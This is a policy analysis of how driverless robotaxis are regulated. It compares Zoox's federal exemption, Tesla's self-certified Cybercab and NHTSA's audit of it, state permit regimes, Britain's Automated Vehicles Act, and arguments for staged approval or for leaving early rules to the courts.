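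Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) recounts that Zoox agreed to seek an exemption after about two years of deadlock. In August 2025 NHTSA allowed demonstration rides. As one condition, the U.S. Department of Transportation required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met the federal standards. Zoox could then offer rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco but could not charge for them.

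Zoox needed a commercial exemption to sell rides, and NHTSA granted it in July 2026. The exemption excuses Zoox from parts of eight standards and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year until 31 July 2028. NHTSA granted it because it found that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a car meeting every standard. Smart Cities Dive reports that Zoox still had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge passengers.

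The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, had filed a comment supporting the request. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) quotes the group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, as saying that "there really was no data behind the promises". NHTSA may have seen better evidence than he did, because Zoox had submitted some material confidentially. The documents that NHTSA (2026) lists as public include the owner's manual, an airbag label and instructions for rescue crews, but nobody could use these to estimate how often the car might hit a cyclist.

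The exemption includes a condition on how Zoox's vehicles drive. NHTSA will issue the company "Operational Authorizations" that it can widen as the technology matures. The agency can set these terms only because the vehicle lacks equipment such as a brake pedal and wipers. A robotaxi with ordinary controls needs no exemption, so NHTSA can't set similar terms for it. NHTSA expects that exemptions may become unnecessary once it has rewritten the hardware standards. It would then lose this power over Zoox too, unless the driving rules were ready.

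### Tesla certifies the Cybercab itself

Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, but Tesla did not ask for an exemption. It told NHTSA that the car met all applicable standards, and on 3 September 2026 it began paid rides in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) gives the number of cars as about 1,000. One of the audit's questions is how far Tesla's certification depended on the company's deciding that some standards did not apply.

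Axios attributes Tesla's choice to the limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of Cybercabs.

| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Federal basis for paid rides | Exemption from parts of eight standards | Tesla's own certification |
| Limit on numbers | 2,500 a year for two years | None |
| Federal finding about safety before paid rides | Overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant car | None |
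| Special federal terms for driving | Operational Authorizations | None |

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) describes several of them. The brake standard states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and NHTSA asked how a car without one could comply. It also asked about mirrors and turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back.

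Another request concerned temporary controls. Tesla might have attached a wheel and pedals to certify the car and then removed them, but a separate rule prohibits manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

Tesla had until 30 September to reply. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of Tesla's answer is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding since.

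Tesla can reasonably argue that a foot brake is useless at best in a car with no driver, and that a passenger might step on it by accident. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement. But Zoox made much the same argument in 2022 without persuading the agency, and if a maker may decide for itself which standards apply, its declaration that it meets "all applicable" standards means much less. Tesla could have applied for an exemption while it waited for the new rule. It may still seek one if the audit goes badly, since NHTSA announced in July that cars built before an exemption was granted could qualify, but the limit on the number of cars would then apply.

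None of this shows whether the Cybercab drives safely. A car can fail the audit because it lacks a pedal, however well it drives, and passing doesn't mean it will avoid hitting pedestrians.

### What outsiders can learn from confidential evidence

NHTSA can read Tesla's confidential answers and use them to do its job, but the confidentiality prevents everyone else from judging how well it has done that job.

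Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the Cybercab complies. If NHTSA would clear 95% of compliant cars and 20% of non-compliant ones, learning that it cleared the Cybercab should raise her confidence in compliance to 83%. If the agency were so keen to help the industry that it would clear 60% of non-compliant cars, the same news should raise her confidence only to 61%. Without seeing the evidence, she has to guess how strict NHTSA is.

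The signs are mixed. Axios quotes Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, telling investors, "I feel like we have a partner there", and the government openly wants more driverless cars on the road. Yet the agency opened its audit on the first day of service, and it had already resisted Zoox for two years.

Tesla's confidentiality requests cover how it interpreted the standards as well as engineering details, which it has good reason to hide from competitors. Publishing a legal argument about whether a driverless car needs a foot brake would not reveal those details. NHTSA can reject a confidentiality claim it finds unjustified. The agency has published Zoox's letters from the earlier investigation with some passages blacked out, so outsiders may eventually read part of Tesla's reasoning.

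Crash reports are another source, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by ABC News, points out that most companies do not report how many miles their driverless cars cover. Without mileage, a fleet may appear safe only because it is small. Mileage is much less sensitive than source code, and Waymo publishes its own. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that scholars and policymakers still disagree about how much safety data companies should disclose. Requiring companies to disclose mileage and test results, but not their software, would give outsiders most of what they need.

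### California, Texas and Pennsylvania

Federal law governs how companies build vehicles, while the states decide who may drive on their roads. A robotaxi company may therefore need a state's permission even if its vehicle meets every federal standard. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, compared nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026. Seven of the states fall into clear groups:

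| State | What a company needs for driverless operation |
|---|---|
| California | Permits from two agencies, with separate permits for each stage from testing to paid service |
| Pennsylvania | State approval, which rests largely on the company's own certification and on detailed official guidance |
| Texas | State authorisation, with brief requirements such as a recording device |
| Arizona and Washington | A plan for dealing with police, self-certification through a state agency, and reports after launch |
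| Georgia and North Carolina | Registration, insurance and compliance with ordinary law |

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles handles the technology and the Public Utilities Commission handles the passenger service. A permit covers only the roads and conditions in which the company has certified that the car can drive. In Pennsylvania, the developer defines those conditions. The approval never expires, but the developer must apply again to expand the conditions. Texas sets no such conditions and forbids its cities from regulating driverless vehicles.

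A permit is most useful after something has gone wrong. Permits let California stop Cruise three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and ban Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, without waiting for a federal recall. A permit is less useful as a test of how well a car drives, because much of the evidence comes from the company.

California's system also takes a lot of staff, as Ahsan and colleagues point out, and a small state may have nobody who can judge the software. Companies dislike having to satisfy each state separately. In a 2025 industry survey, more than 93% of chief executives said a federal framework was the most important step towards safe deployment, though their support would presumably weaken if it resembled California's. Fifty systems do let states learn from one another's mistakes, but to do so they need comparable figures for crashes and mileage.

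### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain already required ordinary cars to get official type approval before they could be sold. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, adds an approval for a vehicle's ability to drive itself. A vehicle qualifies only if it can do so safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road. The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for judging this. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

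This is a higher standard than the average driver, with whom Waymo compares its cars. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million, while drunk, tired and reckless drivers cover the rest and have eleven per million. The average is then two per million. A driverless car with 1.5 would have 25% fewer injury crashes than the average driver but 50% more than a careful one. A car with 82% fewer than the average, the reduction Waymo's cars achieved, would have 0.36 and easily meet both standards.

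The fairer comparison depends on which driver the car replaces. Even a mediocre robotaxi makes the road safer if its passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, but it would have to be much better to improve on a sober professional driver. The careful driver's safety record is also harder to measure, because police records don't divide the country's mileage between careful and careless drivers.

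The Act makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for how the vehicle drives. That company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to do the job. If no one on board can take over the driving, the journey also needs a licensed operator. Officials can fine either company and can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation.

Both companies must give the authorities safety information. Providing false or misleading information, or withholding what the law requires, is a crime, and a more serious one if a death or serious injury follows. Specialist inspectors can also investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. Under these rules, a company could not safely rely on a video call to tell officials that its car had dragged someone. But the duty is only to inform the government, so how much the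 public sees will depend on what the government publishes.

The Act did not open the roads to driverless cars at once, because Parliament left most of the detail to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Autonomous Vehicle International reported on 3 September 2026, the day of the Cybercab's launch, that Uber and the British company Wayve had begun the country's first autonomous rides, in London. By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles in the United States. By waiting, Britain avoided the risks of driverless cars but may also have lost lives they would have saved.

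### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared how many lives would be saved by allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers and by waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In their model, the cars improve as they drive more, so an early start saves lives at once and speeds up the improvement. The early start saved more lives under nearly all the assumptions they tried about how fast the cars spread and improved, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

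An essay from AIER, an American free-market institute, makes a similar argument with simpler figures. More than 42,000 people died on American roads in 2021. If widespread use of driverless cars cut that to 41,000, each year of delay would mean a thousand more deaths, even though the cars would still kill people. The essay argues that regulators compare a new technology with perfection instead of with tired and angry drivers. It also argues that specifications fixed in advance override what makers know about improving the safety of their own products. The rule requiring a foot brake in a driverless car is a good example.

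AIER's figure of a thousand lives is right for a rule that delays the whole technology's growth by a year, but not for one that makes a single company wait while others carry on. In the first case, the eventual loss would equal a year of the technology's benefits at full scale. Robotaxis now do very little of the country's driving. Waymo covers about 200 million miles a year, in which human drivers at the national rate would be involved in about two deaths. Stopping its whole service for a year would therefore lead directly to about two more deaths and, by Waymo's own estimate, some 600 more injury crashes.

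A more serious weakness of the argument is that somebody has to know the cars are 10% safer. To have an 80% chance of confirming a death rate 10% below the human one, at 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 55 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than 270 years at its current pace. The same test for injuries would take less than 800 million miles, or about four years. RAND's model shows what would follow if the cars were slightly safer, but a regulator assessing a new company that has driven a million miles can't tell whether its cars are 10% safer or 10% more dangerous.

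Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology and delay it further. Cruise's business never recovered from the dragging. I think concealment did much of the damage, and Waymo has survived several recalls, but this supports disclosure rules at least as much as it supports letting companies start without permission.

### Approval in stages, as for drugs

If the main benefit of starting early is experience, a small, closely watched fleet can provide some of it. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), London and Danks proposed that governments approve driverless cars in stages, as they do new medicines.

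Officials test a car's parts under known conditions, and they test human drivers briefly, trusting them to apply the same skills elsewhere. A driverless car has to recognise for itself what sort of situation it is in, and London and Danks argue that neither kind of test checks this. They doubt that a fixed pass mark ever could, because nobody can list all the situations in advance. If they are right, NHTSA will struggle to write the objective driving standards it has promised.

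They would approve a combination of vehicle, software and setting. A lorry that carries parcels between a few depots needs one approval, and the identical lorry delivering to any address in the city needs another. The stages would run as follows:

| Stage | Where the car drives | What the tester wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Simulations and closed tracks | Where it fails |
| Transitional | Public roads, starting with easy conditions and adding harder ones | Whether it copes with situations its makers expected, and what they missed |
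| Confirmatory | Its intended setting, at first with engineers supervising | How reliable it is |

London and Danks call a claim such as two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative" unless the company describes the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's experience supports this view, since its cars had an excellent record on city streets but then had trouble on freeways. California's permits and Zoox's Operational Authorizations already apply a version of this idea.

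London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the combination changes, and the strongest objection is that software is updated frequently. A full review of every update would slow the improvements that RAND's estimate of lives saved depends on. A regulator could rerun automated tests for routine updates and save the full review for new settings, such as snow or freeways. However, the update that made Waymo's cars drive on past school buses probably looked routine, so this would work only if the automated tests included a school bus.

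Pedestrians around a test car, unlike people who enter a drug trial, have not agreed to the risk. Introducing the car in stages endangers far fewer of them while its faults are still unknown than starting with a full commercial service does.

### Leaving it to the courts

*Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* (Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov, 2019) draws on Hayek to argue that judges should make the early rules for driverless cars. Facts about accidents are scattered among the people involved, and most citizens have no reason to send what they know to a legislature. Litigants do bring it to court, because they want a judge to settle their dispute. The court gets this information free, while a government would have to pay someone to collect it.

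They concede that courts are bad at obtaining predictions. Suppose a sick smoker is suing a tobacco company for £50,000 and a study costing £100,000 would help. The smoker won't pay for the study, even if it would benefit the whole country, and judges can't commission it, though a legislature can. A legislature is also the better judge of technologies whose dangers nobody can foresee, because that judgment is about how much uncertainty the public will accept.

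Kołacz and colleagues consider driverless cars a matter for the courts, since everyone knows that the main danger is a collision and only its frequency is in doubt. They cite the early motor car, to which American judges first applied the rules for horses, requiring drivers to look and listen when approaching a railway crossing. As accidents increased, judges required drivers to stop as well. Legislatures took over later, when traffic law had become too complicated to develop case by case.

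AIER adds that liability and insurance already deal with ordinary car accidents and give drivers a reason to be careful. Both should work better for robotaxis than they did for New York's batteries, because Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla have plenty of money and cannot reopen under another name. Liability also protects bystanders, since a pedestrian can sue without having been a customer. A court can also order a company to hand over documents that the public would not otherwise see.

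But courts are poorly placed to learn the one thing that Kołacz and colleagues think is unknown. They hear about crashes but not the millions of uneventful miles between them, so a judge who hears ten cases can't tell whether ten is many or few. Nobody sues over a near miss either, and Waymo's cars could pass any number of school buses without anyone filing an injury claim.

The tobacco example also applies to software. A pedestrian with a $20,000 injury will not pay experts $200,000 to find the fault in a driving program. Kołacz and colleagues accept that such faults may be hard to prove. Companies can also settle the cases that look most damaging. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving its Full Self-Driving software. A settlement may compensate the family fairly, but it leaves no judgment for other courts to follow, and the evidence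 often stays private.

Small rules made in advance can make lawsuits much more informative. Texas requires little of robotaxi companies, but it does require a recording device, so an injured pedestrian's lawyer can at least demand the recording.
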